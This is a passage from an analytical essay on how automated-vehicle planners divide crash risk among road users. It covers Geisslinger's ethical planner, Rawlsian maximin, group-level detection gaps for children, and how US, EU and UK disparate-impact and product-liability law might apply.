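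The fourth term gives less weight to the risk of people who cause danger, such as a cyclist who breaks a traffic rule. Motor vehicles always carry a small amount of responsibility because of their mass. If young children run into the road more often than adults, this term would shift risk towards children even though age is not part of it.

The formula in the preprint also has a flaw, because it divides the first term by the number of road users, *n*, but not the fourth. With three road users, a person with an *r* of 0.5 counts for 1/3 − 1/2, or −1/6, of w(B). The planner could then lower the value of its cost function by putting that person in more danger, which the preprint explicitly describes as something to avoid. Geisslinger fixes this in his thesis by also dividing the fourth term by *n*. Simulations of the planner left out responsibility because the simulated road users never reacted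 to the car.

The preprint leaves the weights to public debate and uses equal weights for illustration. For the thesis, 247 people answered nine questions online about how to divide risk between two strangers. In a sample question, option A gives one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and the other person no risk. Option B gives the first person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1, the worst possible. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the choice shows whether someone cares more about equality (B) or about avoiding the worst injury (A).

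The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. The participants were not a representative sample, and Geisslinger points out that an average of conflicting views is a compromise, not a consensus.

### Two people, three paths and levelling down

The principles disagree even in very simple cases. Suppose a car can take one of three paths past two people, with these risks (far higher than on a real street, to keep the numbers readable):

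| Path | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Y | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Z | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks X, while one that minimises the highest risk to any one person picks Y. People can reasonably disagree about which is better, since Y raises the total risk by 0.01 but doesn't leave person 1 bearing all of it.

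A planner that minimises only inequality ranks Y and Z equally, although Z is more than twice as dangerous for both people. It also ranks Z above X, even though switching from X to Z raises person 1's risk from 0.04 to 0.06 and person 2's from 0 to 0.06. This is levelling down, and here even the worse-off person loses. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods for making machine learning fair similarly reach equality by degrading performance for the better-off group. For instance, an engineer could equalise a pedestrian detector's miss rates by discarding correct detections of adults until it missed adults as often as children.

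One reply is to make equality one term among several. Any weight on total risk, however small, then makes Y better than Z. This defence is only partial, because a large enough weight on equality can still favour levelling down. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 0.04 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.04 and 0.03, with the same greatest harm. The second path is worse for one person and better for nobody. If the planner minimises the average risk plus the difference between the two risks, weighted equally, the first path scores 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055 and the second scores 0.035 + 0.01 = 0.045, so the planner picks the second.

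A little algebra gives the limit. If the safest person's risk rises by a small amount *d*, the average risk rises by *d*/*n* and the average difference between pairs falls by 2*d*/*n*. The change therefore lowers the cost whenever

w(E) > w(B) / 2.

The equal weights in the 2022 simulations exceed this limit, while the survey's weights of 0.12 and 0.53 are well within it. In a real car, the equality weight should be less than half the weight on total risk.

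Another reply is to replace equality with minimax group fairness, which requires the policy whose worst-off group does best:

choose the policy that minimises the highest value of E[H | A = a] across groups *a*.

A rule that minimizes the highest risk picks Y and would never exchange X for Z, if each of the two people is treated as a group. It allows any inequality that doesn't make the worst-off group worse off. But it ranks (0.04, 0.01) and (0.04, 0.03) equally, because the highest risk is the same, so it needs a further rule that compares the next-highest risk. It would also choose (0.039, 0.039) over (0.04, 0), nearly doubling the total risk to lower one person's risk by 0.001. A planner could limit this by also giving the total some weight.

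Geisslinger and colleagues' worst-off term does not always favour the path with the lower maximum individual risk. Suppose person 1 has a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 on path X, and each person on path Y has a 5 per cent chance of a harm of 0.5. The term favours X because it compares the harms without their probabilities, and 0.4 is less than 0.5. But person 1's risk on X, probability times harm, is 0.04, and each person's risk on Y is 0.025.

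### Who gained and who lost in simulation

The thesis compares six planners on the same 2,000 simulated scenarios. The table shows the total harm from the collisions that happened, where a collision with the worst possible injury counts as 1. The figures for other vehicles are the total for everyone outside the car minus the figures for pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | The car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
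|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, ignores risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish, the car's risk only | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Combined, with survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The combined planner reduced harm by 81 per cent for pedestrians and cyclists, 51 per cent for other vehicles and 23 per cent for the car, compared with the conventional planner. Most of the overall reduction comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner cut total harm by nearly half.

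In Geisslinger's results, pedestrians and cyclists suffered 1.91 less harm than under the selfish planner, while the car suffered 0.51 more and other vehicles 1.07 more. People in other vehicles therefore took on about twice as much of the harm as the car did, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car. Grouping these people with pedestrians hides that increase. Differences of this size could come from one or two serious crashes, however. The car's average calculated risk, which doesn't depend on a few crashes, was 49 per cent higher than under the selfish planner.

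The planner that considered only equality came close to levelling down. Compared with minimising total risk, it reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.69 units but increased harm to people in vehicles by about 6 units. The greatest-harm planner did even worse, causing more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did. Because it ignores probability, it will choose a certain collision with a harm of 0.3 over a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision with a harm of 0.35.

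With the survey's weights, the combined planner performed almost the same as one that minimised total risk. The fairness terms reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 0.08 units and increased overall harm by 0.31, both too small to mean much. The cap on risk had a larger effect. A cap of one in 100,000 reduced the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00, while the shares borne by the car, pedestrians and others hardly changed. A tighter cap of one in a million gave a total of 12.73. Slowing down can cause a simulated crash when the surrounding traffic never reacts, so this rise may not reflect what would happen on real roads.

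Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argued that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The table confirms that the principles conflict. This doesn't invalidate a formula designed to trade them off, but the ethics of the result then depend mostly on the weights, and a survey of 247 volunteers is a weak basis for choosing them. TUM (2023) announced that its research vehicle EDGAR would test the software on the road, but the thesis, which the university accepted in April 2024, reports only simulations.

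### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The idea of protecting the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. He argued that they would choose the rules under which the worst-off do best, a strategy called maximin. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) applies maximin to a car that must harm either pedestrians or its passengers.

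Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) sets out the procedure. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each possible action, then picks the action whose lowest probability is highest. If two actions tie, it compares their next-lowest probabilities, and so on. If they tie on every probability, it chooses between them at random.

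In the blog's example, four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes, it will still hit them, and each will have a 5 per cent chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, its one passenger will have a 1 per cent chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. The algorithm compares 5 per cent with 1 per cent and brakes. Braking leads to an expected 3.81 deaths, compared with 1.03 from swerving. If the survival chances were swapped, the car would swerve. Real severity models are much too uncertain for four lives to depend on a difference of four percentage points.

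Leben answers that every moral rule gives strange results in some cases if a car follows it consistently, and that this result looks less strange to someone who doesn't know which of the five people they will be. The second answer is weaker. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 24 per cent chance of surviving if the car braked and a 79 per cent chance if it swerved, so a self-interested person behind the veil would surely choose to swerve.

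Critics also question whether Rawls's theory applies to dividing risk. He wrote about distributing "primary goods", such as rights and income, which people want whatever their plans in life. Survival is such a good, but a probability of survival is a gamble on one, and standard decision theory doesn't evaluate gambles by their worst outcome alone. Geisslinger also cites the objection that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off, which is one reason he combines it with other principles.

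Leben also considers counting each person's remaining years of life, which German law would not allow a car to do when lives are at stake. Another worry is that people might take fewer precautions, because the algorithm protects whoever is most likely to die. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, this is unlikely because such dilemmas are rare and a seat belt or helmet is useful on all other trips.

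### Unequal vulnerability and other people's perspectives

In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* that driverless cars redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. It also recommended that developers treat dilemmas as a matter of distributing risk according to shared ethical principles. Geisslinger considers that his planner fulfills the first recommendation, because its severity model distinguishes people inside vehicles from people outside and its equality term then reduces the difference between their risks.

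This fulfils it only between types of road user. Because the model leaves out age, it can't compensate for an older pedestrian's greater fragility. Even between types, equality has a low weight in the survey, and pedestrians in the 2022 simulations still faced more risk than the car.

Perception can be unequal too. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that when a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its own software may know exactly where both vehicles will go, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there. The same manoeuvre is then low-risk from one perspective and high-risk from the other. Their planner, published in February 2026, therefore estimates both:

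- egoistic cost, the risk to the car given what it knows about the others;
- altruistic cost, the risk to the others given what they probably know about the car;
- collective cost, the average of the two.

At a T-junction, the collective planner waited for an oncoming vehicle that the egoistic planner turned in front of. It merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but otherwise slowed down and took a larger one. It lost little time, travelling 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average in the T-junction scenarios, compared with 52.3 for the egoistic planner.

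The altruistic planner, which gives no weight to the car's own passengers, did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without making others consistently safer than the collective planner did, so it is a poor model of consideration for others.

Tolksdorf and colleagues say that Geisslinger's planner accounts for none of these asymmetries. This criticism is unfair on severity, since Geisslinger's model calculates separate harm values for the two parties to a collision, but it is right about what other people can see. Tolksdorf's planner also has limits. Its creators set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at three levels, because good models of it don't exist yet, and the scenarios cover turning, merging and highway driving, so they provide little evidence about pedestrians. The collective cost also adds up risks regardless of who bears them, so the planner would pick X in the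 example of the three paths.

### Fair scenes and unequal groups

All these planners compare the people in one scene over the next few seconds, but a group's injury rate depends on what happens across millions of scenes. Suppose a fleet meets two pedestrians in each of a million scenes and always divides the risk equally between them.

| Place | Scenes | Pedestrians | Risk to each, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
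| Quiet street | 500,000 | Two from group A | 1 |
| High street | 200,000 | One from each group | 2 |
| Fast road | 300,000 | Two from group B | 4 |

The equality term is zero in every scene, but members of group B face three times the risk per encounter. Group A's risk adds up to 1.4 over 1.2 million encounters, or about 1.2 in a million, while group B's adds up to 2.8 over 800,000 encounters, or 3.5 in a million. The difference comes from where people walk, and the planner never compares risk between locations.

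A planner could not fully compensate on the high street, the only place where the groups meet. Even if it shifted all the risk there onto group A, group B would still face a risk of 3 in a million per encounter, compared with 1.5 in a million for group A. The car would also have to recognise who belonged to which group and deliberately endanger one group.

The cap on acceptable risk works better because it sets the same limit in every scene. If the car could keep each pedestrian's risk at or below 2 in a million by slowing down on the fast road, group B's average would fall from 3.5 to 2 in a million and nobody else's risk would rise. But a cap helps only when the car has a path that meets it. In Geisslinger's simulations, the cap barely changed how harm was shared between types of road user.

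Groups can also face unequal risk when they walk in the same places, because the planner can only divide risk between people it has detected. Suppose a child and an adult are both present in 1,000 scenes, and the planner gives each a risk of 2 in a million in the 900 where it detects both. In the other 100, it misses the child and steers away from the adult, which leaves the adult with a risk of 1 in a million and the child with 10 in a million. The child's average risk is then 2.8 in a million and the adult's 1.9, but no unfairness between them appears in the planner's own records. Geisslinger acknowledges that his planner doesn't correct for poorer detection of some groups and leaves the problem to the perception software.

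However, risks that are unequal in each scene can average out to be equal between groups. If the car always takes path X and each group is in the worse position half the time, both groups have an average risk of 0.02. Path Y, which divides the risk equally in every scene, would give both 0.025. Insisting on equality in every scene would then make both groups less safe, which is a strong argument for minimising total risk.

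The argument depends on the groups taking turns. Liu points out that a fleet repeats its choices. If the person in the worse position is usually the one half hidden by a parked car, the risk will fall on children again and again. This pattern would not be visible in single scenes. Geisslinger found that different planners, such as the selfish and combined planners, chose paths that were hard to tell apart in any one scenario, even though the harm to pedestrians and cyclists differed by more than half across all 2,000 scenarios.

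Minimax group fairness is therefore more useful for choosing a fleet's settings than for choosing a path. Engineers could run each candidate setting through the same large set of scenes, weighted by how often the fleet encounters them, and compare the average risk of the worst-off group. In the example of the three streets, that risk would be 2 in a million with the cap and 3.5 in a million with the other setting. The equality term could not reflect this difference in any of the million scenes.

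## Disparate-impact law applied to injury risk

No law requires a company to choose its fleet's settings by how the worst-off group fares. The closest American doctrine is disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it burdens one group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. (Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.) Disparate impact developed in employment law and covers very few pedestrians. But courts have spent half a century working out when an unintended gap between groups calls for a remedy, and their step-by-step analysis can be tried on a pedestrian detector.

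### From Griggs to a three-step test

In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), a company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the jobs well, and both excluded black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation", and called business necessity the "touchstone" (passages reprinted in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*).

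The court narrowed the doctrine in Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other staff were mostly white. It held that such an imbalance proves nothing until the workers identify the particular practice that caused it. Congress kept that requirement in 1991 but made employers prove their justifications. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for a much weaker doctrine, sets out the resulting steps:

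1. The worker proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer proves that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proving that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The words "equally effective" are not in the statute, and the opinion relies partly on Wards Cove for them. Congress tied the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood the day before the Wards Cove decision, so how effective an alternative must be is open to dispute.

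### A claim about a detector

Suppose these steps applied to pedestrians. A shuttle operator uses a detector that misses 42 per cent of children and 12 per cent of adults, as YOLOX did in Li and Chen's tests, and the parents of an injured girl sue.

Plaintiffs must first name the practice they are challenging, which could be the choice of detector, its confidence threshold or the shuttle's speed past parked cars. If one neural network does everything from reading the camera to turning the wheel, they may be unable to separate these elements. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets workers challenge a whole decision-making process when its elements can't be separated for analysis.

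The operator would reply that it didn't make children short or park the cars that hide them, but Griggs is a good answer to that. Duke Power hadn't created the segregated schools that left many black applicants without diplomas, but its diploma requirement turned their disadvantage into exclusion from jobs. A detector that works badly on small people similarly turns their size into a higher risk of injury. The operator has a stronger defence where a gap in injuries comes from differences in exposure, which the detector doesn't cause.

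Published averages wouldn't be enough to prove causation, since they describe how research detectors perform on single images. The parents would need tests of the operator's own system, and the operator would hold most of the data.

A claim about skin tone would probably fail at this step, because Li and colleagues' revised results show no average burden on darker-skinned pedestrians that a defendant would have to justify. A claim against a particular product could still succeed, since some detectors did miss darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people.

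If the parents prove their case, the operator has to justify the practice. It could argue that a higher threshold prevents needless braking, which can injure passengers and cause rear-end collisions. A demanding reading of business necessity would require evidence that the threshold does this. The Office of Legal Counsel would accept any practice that is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Saving passengers a few seconds is a valid business purpose, so that standard would excuse almost any threshold and is a poor test when the burden is physical injury.

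The parents could then propose an alternative, such as the lower of the two detector thresholds in the earlier example, which found 120 more children but caused 350 more false alarms. The opinion treats an alternative as inadequate if it is more costly, or even if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, so the extra false alarms alone would be enough for the operator to win.

A better detector, such as Cascade R-CNN, would be a stronger proposal, but the parents must also show that it has less disparate impact. Whether it does depends on the measure. The difference between its miss rates for children and adults is smaller than YOLOX's, but the ratio is higher. A court that looked only at the ratio would reject Cascade R-CNN, even though it detects 15 more of every 100 children than YOLOX does.

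### The four-fifths rule

American agencies have a rule of thumb for how large a disparity must be. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Treating detection as the equivalent of selection gives these results:

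| | Li and colleagues' average | A much better detector | A detector that finds every adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children detected | 56.1% | 99.5% | 80% |
| Adults detected | 76.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Ratio of detection rates | 0.74 | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ratio of miss rates, children to adults | 1.8 | 5 | No limit |

The second detector passes easily although it misses children five times as often as adults. The third passes although it misses one child in five and no adults.

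The reason lies in the arithmetic of favourable outcomes. If *c* and *a* are the miss rates for children and adults, the rule compares

(1 − c) / (1 − a),

which is close to 1 − (c − a) when both rates are small. The rule therefore asks, in effect, whether the gap is more than about 20 percentage points. That can make sense for hiring, where an employer may select 30 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another. Over a year, nearly everyone in every group avoids being hurt by an automated vehicle. If such vehicles injured one child in 100 and no adults, which would be a catastrophe, the ratio of uninjured children to uninjured adults would still be 0.99.

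Applying the rule to bad outcomes instead creates a different problem. The adults' miss rate divided by the children's is 0.54 for Li and colleagues' average and 0.2 for the much better detector. Both fail, but the better detector fails by more, even though it misses 5 children in 1,000 instead of 439. When injuries are rare, chance alone could also cause a failure, since two injuries in one group and three in another give a ratio of 0.67.

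Under the regulation, smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. An auditor who tested the better detector on 2,000 children and 2,000 adults would expect it to miss 10 children and 2 adults, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. If those rates held over a million encounters with each group, the detector would miss 4,000 more children than adults. The practical significance of that difference depends on how many of the misses last long enough to cause a collision. A court would learn far more from examining both kinds of significance than from the 0.996 ratio of detection rates.

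### Whose duty it is

The parents' real difficulty comes before any of these steps, because disparate-impact law binds particular kinds of organisation.

| US law | Who owes the duty | Features protected | Could an injured pedestrian use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employers | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Only as an employee |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employers | Age 40 and over | Only as an employee |
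| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, sellers and lenders | Race, sex, disability, having children and others | Only in a dispute connected with housing |
| Title VI | Recipients of federal money | Race, colour, national origin | Only for intentional discrimination |
| Age Discrimination Act of 1975 | Recipients of federal money | Age, including childhood | Possibly |
| Disability law | Public bodies, transport companies and recipients of federal money | Disability | Possibly, against a public body |

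A robotaxi company that takes no federal money owes people on the pavement no duty under the first five laws. These laws are even less likely to apply to the carmaker that built the detector, unless it is itself the employer or the recipient of federal money. The duty would fall on an organisation that bought the vehicle, although only the maker can retrain the software. A buyer can partly fix this by demanding test results for each group before signing the contract.

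Title VII fits best when the person at risk is a worker. If a warehouse's automated trucks detected darker-skinned workers less reliably, those workers could argue that choosing the trucks was an employment practice with a disparate impact. They would still have to persuade a court that a higher risk of injury adversely affects their status as employees, a less familiar argument than one about hiring.

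The Fair Housing Act is unusual in protecting families with children. In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act. Tenants might therefore bring a claim against a landlord whose estate had an automated shuttle that failed to detect children. The court also warned that a statistical disparity alone must not create liability.

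Title VI looks more promising for public streets because so much transport depends on federal money, but in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) the Supreme Court limited its use against unintentional discrimination. Alabama gave its driving-licence test only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued under federal regulations that banned practices with a discriminatory effect. The court held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private individuals can't sue to enforce regulations that go further. It assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After the ruling, a pedestrian could complain about a federally funded shuttle's unequal effects only to a government agency.

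For children, the closest law is the little-used Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which applies to federally funded programmes and protects people of every age. Its general regulations have long allowed a practice that affects age groups unequally only if it is directly and substantially related to the programme's normal operation or statutory purpose. A transit agency could defend some false-alarm settings on that basis, but it would have more trouble defending a detector that works less well for everyone than an affordable alternative. An injured child's family would have to complain to the funding agency before suing, and could obtain an order to change the practice but not compensation.

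Disability law mainly protects people who use a service. A wheelchair user whom a robotaxi refuses to carry has a familiar kind of claim. The claim is less familiar if the robotaxi fails to detect them at a crossing, because they aren't its customer. A claim against a public body is easier to imagine, since a federal appeals court held in Barden v. Sacramento (2002) that a city's pavements are among the services it must make accessible. The Supreme Court has also been cautious about unequal effects in disability law. In Alexander v. Choate (1985) it assumed that the ban on disability discrimination in federally funded programmes covers some unequal effects, but refused to extend it to all of them.

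No court appears to have heard a disparate-impact claim about how well a vehicle detects people. The obstacles above are probably enough to explain this, so the lack of cases does not show that vehicles detect all groups equally well.

### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025, the US government has been removing disparate impact from its rules. In an executive order that month, President Trump directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and told the Attorney General to repeal or amend the Title VI regulations that contained them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Department of Justice (2025) changed its regulations that December.

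The Department of Transportation (2026) followed on 11 June 2026, deleting the clause that stopped recipients of its money from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. A complaint about an automated shuttle and skin tone would have relied on that clause. The department now accepts Title VI complaints only about intentional discrimination. It considered keeping a limited version of the clause for some highway and transit cases but concluded that any version would go beyond the statute. It also acknowledged that the change might leave some problems unaddressed. Recipients should still have racial data available, and the department can use statistics as evidence of intent. Statistics will seldom help in a complaint about a detector, because a detector can miss one group more often without anyone intending it.

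The department skipped the usual public consultation, relying on an exception for rules about grants. Public Advocates, a civil-rights law firm in California, argues that the law required consultation. The firm also warns that, without disparate-impact analysis, communities will be unable to challenge harms such as cuts to bus lines.

Other departments have done the same. The health department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 24 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. That removes an obvious basis for complaints about triage scores that overestimate deaths among Black patients. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change for schools that month. The housing department's changes were still proposals in August, when it reopened its consultation (HUD,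 2026).

The four-fifths rule may also be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the withdrawal of its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but no final rule appears to have been issued yet.

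Disparate impact remains in Title VII, where Congress wrote it in 1991, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers will remain liable even if the guidelines disappear. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts. It would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The opinion argues that Duke Power's history made intent a serious risk, and it relies on a 2026 Supreme Court decision that read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. An employer that followed the opinion could still lose to its workers in court, and former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

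None of the cancelled rules gave pedestrians a claim against a carmaker, so the retreat matters less for automated vehicles than their number suggests. The main loss is the chance that the Department of Transportation would investigate a transit agency for disparate impact. Some state laws fill part of that gap. Illinois, for instance, lets people sue state and local governments over practices that have a discriminatory effect by race, national origin or gender, but not age.

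### When a correction can itself be discrimination

An organisation may break the law by how it closes a gap between groups. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam and threw out the results because white candidates had done much better. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment. The city could have justified doing so only with a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

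Failing the four-fifths rule didn't provide that basis. On the exam for lieutenants, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54 between the black and white pass rates. The court accepted that this disparity was enough to start a disparate-impact claim, but it found no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative. A detector with a ratio of 0.74 fails the rule by a smaller margin, so its failure is even weaker evidence of liability.

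Under Ricci, some ways of correcting a detector carry much more legal risk than others. Adding training pictures of darker-skinned people is one of the safer corrections because it happens before the detector is used, and Ricci expressly allows employers to design a test in advance so that it gives everyone a fair opportunity. Nobody loses a promotion they have earned, and if the miss rates for other groups stay the same, nobody is worse off. If retraining made the detector miss more lighter-skinned people, they would have reason to complain, particularly if the engineers had accepted the extra misses to equalise the rates.

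A separate confidence threshold for each skin tone would be harder to defend. Hardt and colleagues proposed essentially this method for equalising error rates, but Congress banned the equivalent in employment in 1991, when it prohibited different cut-off scores by race or sex on job-related tests. A protective motive wouldn't necessarily make such thresholds lawful. In UAW v. Johnson Controls (1991), the Supreme Court held that a battery maker had discriminated by sex when it barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, even though the company said it was protecting their future children.

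Corrections for children carry less legal risk. Age isn't among the characteristics the US Constitution protects most strictly, and the Office of Legal Counsel leaves age claims out of its argument for that reason. A shuttle that slows down outside a school is therefore legally safe.

Ricci also has limited reach because it was decided under Title VII, which covers employment. A private carmaker that improves detection of one group of pedestrians isn't making an employment decision, so Title VII gives other pedestrians no claim against it. A public transit agency faces more legal risk because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds it directly.

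### Product liability

An injured pedestrian has a much better chance under product liability law, which covers bystanders as well as buyers. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The girl's parents would have to propose a better detector or a lower speed, but they wouldn't have to show that adults face less risk. Meeting a federal safety standard doesn't by itself protect the company from such a claim.

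Juries already hear injury cases involving AI systems. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly liable for a crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The case concerned the system's design and the driver's inattention, and had nothing to do with the victim's demographic group.

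Product liability protects large groups better than small ones because courts weigh the cost of an alternative design against the total harm it would prevent. Suppose a sensor costs $3 million for a fleet and a serious injury is valued at $2 million. If the sensor would prevent two serious injuries to children, its benefit is $4 million, and leaving it out looks unreasonable. If another sensor at the same price would prevent an expected 0.5 serious injuries to wheelchair users, its benefit is only $1 million. The company could reasonably leave that one out, even if each wheelchair user faced ten times the risk of each child. Minimax group fairness would give the wheelchair users priority in that case because their individual risk is higher.

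Compensation can add a further inequality. Damages depend partly on lost earnings, so injuring a well-paid adult may cost a company more than injuring a pensioner just as badly. American courts have also used earnings tables that differ by race and sex, which reduce the damages awarded to members of some groups. California banned such reductions in 2019.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU term for disparate impact is indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. EU law has no four-fifths threshold. The words "would put" suit rare injuries because a claimant could rely on tests of a detector without waiting for enough people to be hurt. "Appropriate and necessary" is a much stricter standard than the Justice Department's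 "rational, convenient, or helpful".

The Court of Justice applied this law to the placement of electricity meters in CHEZ (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six to seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where customers couldn't read them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it did this to prevent tampering. The court held that the practice could discriminate even against a shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma. It left the national court to decide whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less harmful way. A company that programmed its cars to drive less cautiously in one district would raise a similar question.

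Coverage is again the obstacle in EU law, which forbids discrimination by race and sex in access to goods and services. The Bulgarian shopkeeper was an electricity customer, but a pedestrian isn't seeking access to the car that hits her. EU law forbids discrimination by age and disability only in employment, and a 2008 proposal to widen that protection stalled for years. Children therefore have the strongest claim based on the detection evidence but the least support in EU equality law.

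A new product liability directive will help injured people more than equality law does. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. An injured child's family could use that presumption in a claim involving a neural network whose mistakes nobody can fully explain. As in America, they wouldn't need to compare the child with an adult.

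### British law and the missing safety principles

Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines indirect discrimination much as EU law does. Claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in Essop v Home Office (2017), where older and ethnic-minority candidates had failed a civil-service test more often for unknown reasons. This would help women with a claim about the night-time detection gap, which researchers can't yet explain.

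The part of Britain's Equality Act 2010 that covers services and public functions excludes age discrimination against people under 18. Authorising a vehicle is a public function, so a woman or a disabled person could argue that the government discriminated by authorising one that detects them poorly, but a child couldn't make that argument about age.

Public authorities also have a duty to consider equality in their decisions, and this duty could apply to detectors. In Bridges v South Wales Police (2020), a case about face recognition, the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached the duty because they never took reasonable steps to check whether their software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court didn't accept that as an excuse. The court made no finding that the software was biased. A regulator that authorised a driverless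 car without asking for miss rates by group could face the same criticism, even if no one had been injured.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 may eventually determine what the regulator must ask for. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make roads safer overall and automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and on the wider regulations that December. It aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

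Neither aim guarantees that every group benefits. Suppose careful human drivers would injure 10 children and 90 adults a year in a town, and automated vehicles would injure 14 children and 40 adults. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 54, which meets both aims, while children's injuries would rise by 40 per cent. The government could prevent this by including a principle that no group should be less safe than it would be with careful and competent human drivers.

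## Protecting groups equally without weighing personal features

To enforce a principle that no group should be less safe, a regulator has to compare groups, which requires recording people's age, sex or disability. German law forbids a driverless car to weigh those features when it has to endanger one life or another. These two demands mostly concern different stages of the work, so they conflict less than they seem to. Engineers can use group data to measure a finished system, to train it, or to make decisions while the car is driving.

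### What the ban rules out

The argument that the two demands are compatible runs as follows:

1. The ban applies when danger to one human life or another is unavoidable and the car has to choose.
2. An auditor who compares miss rates works with recorded or staged scenes. The results never reach the car, so they can't affect whom it hits.
3. Training a detector to miss fewer children makes the car more likely to know that a child is there. It doesn't make the child's life count for more once the car knows.
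4. A car that slows down near a child, or leaves the child more room, does so before any accident has become unavoidable.
5. The ban therefore rules out only the use of group data at run time to choose between people in an unavoidable accident.

Rule 9 of the German ethics commission also covers only unavoidable accidents, so the argument applies to it. "Danger" again has to mean a concrete threat to somebody's life. The point about training is the easiest to dispute.

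### Can training build the preference in beforehand?

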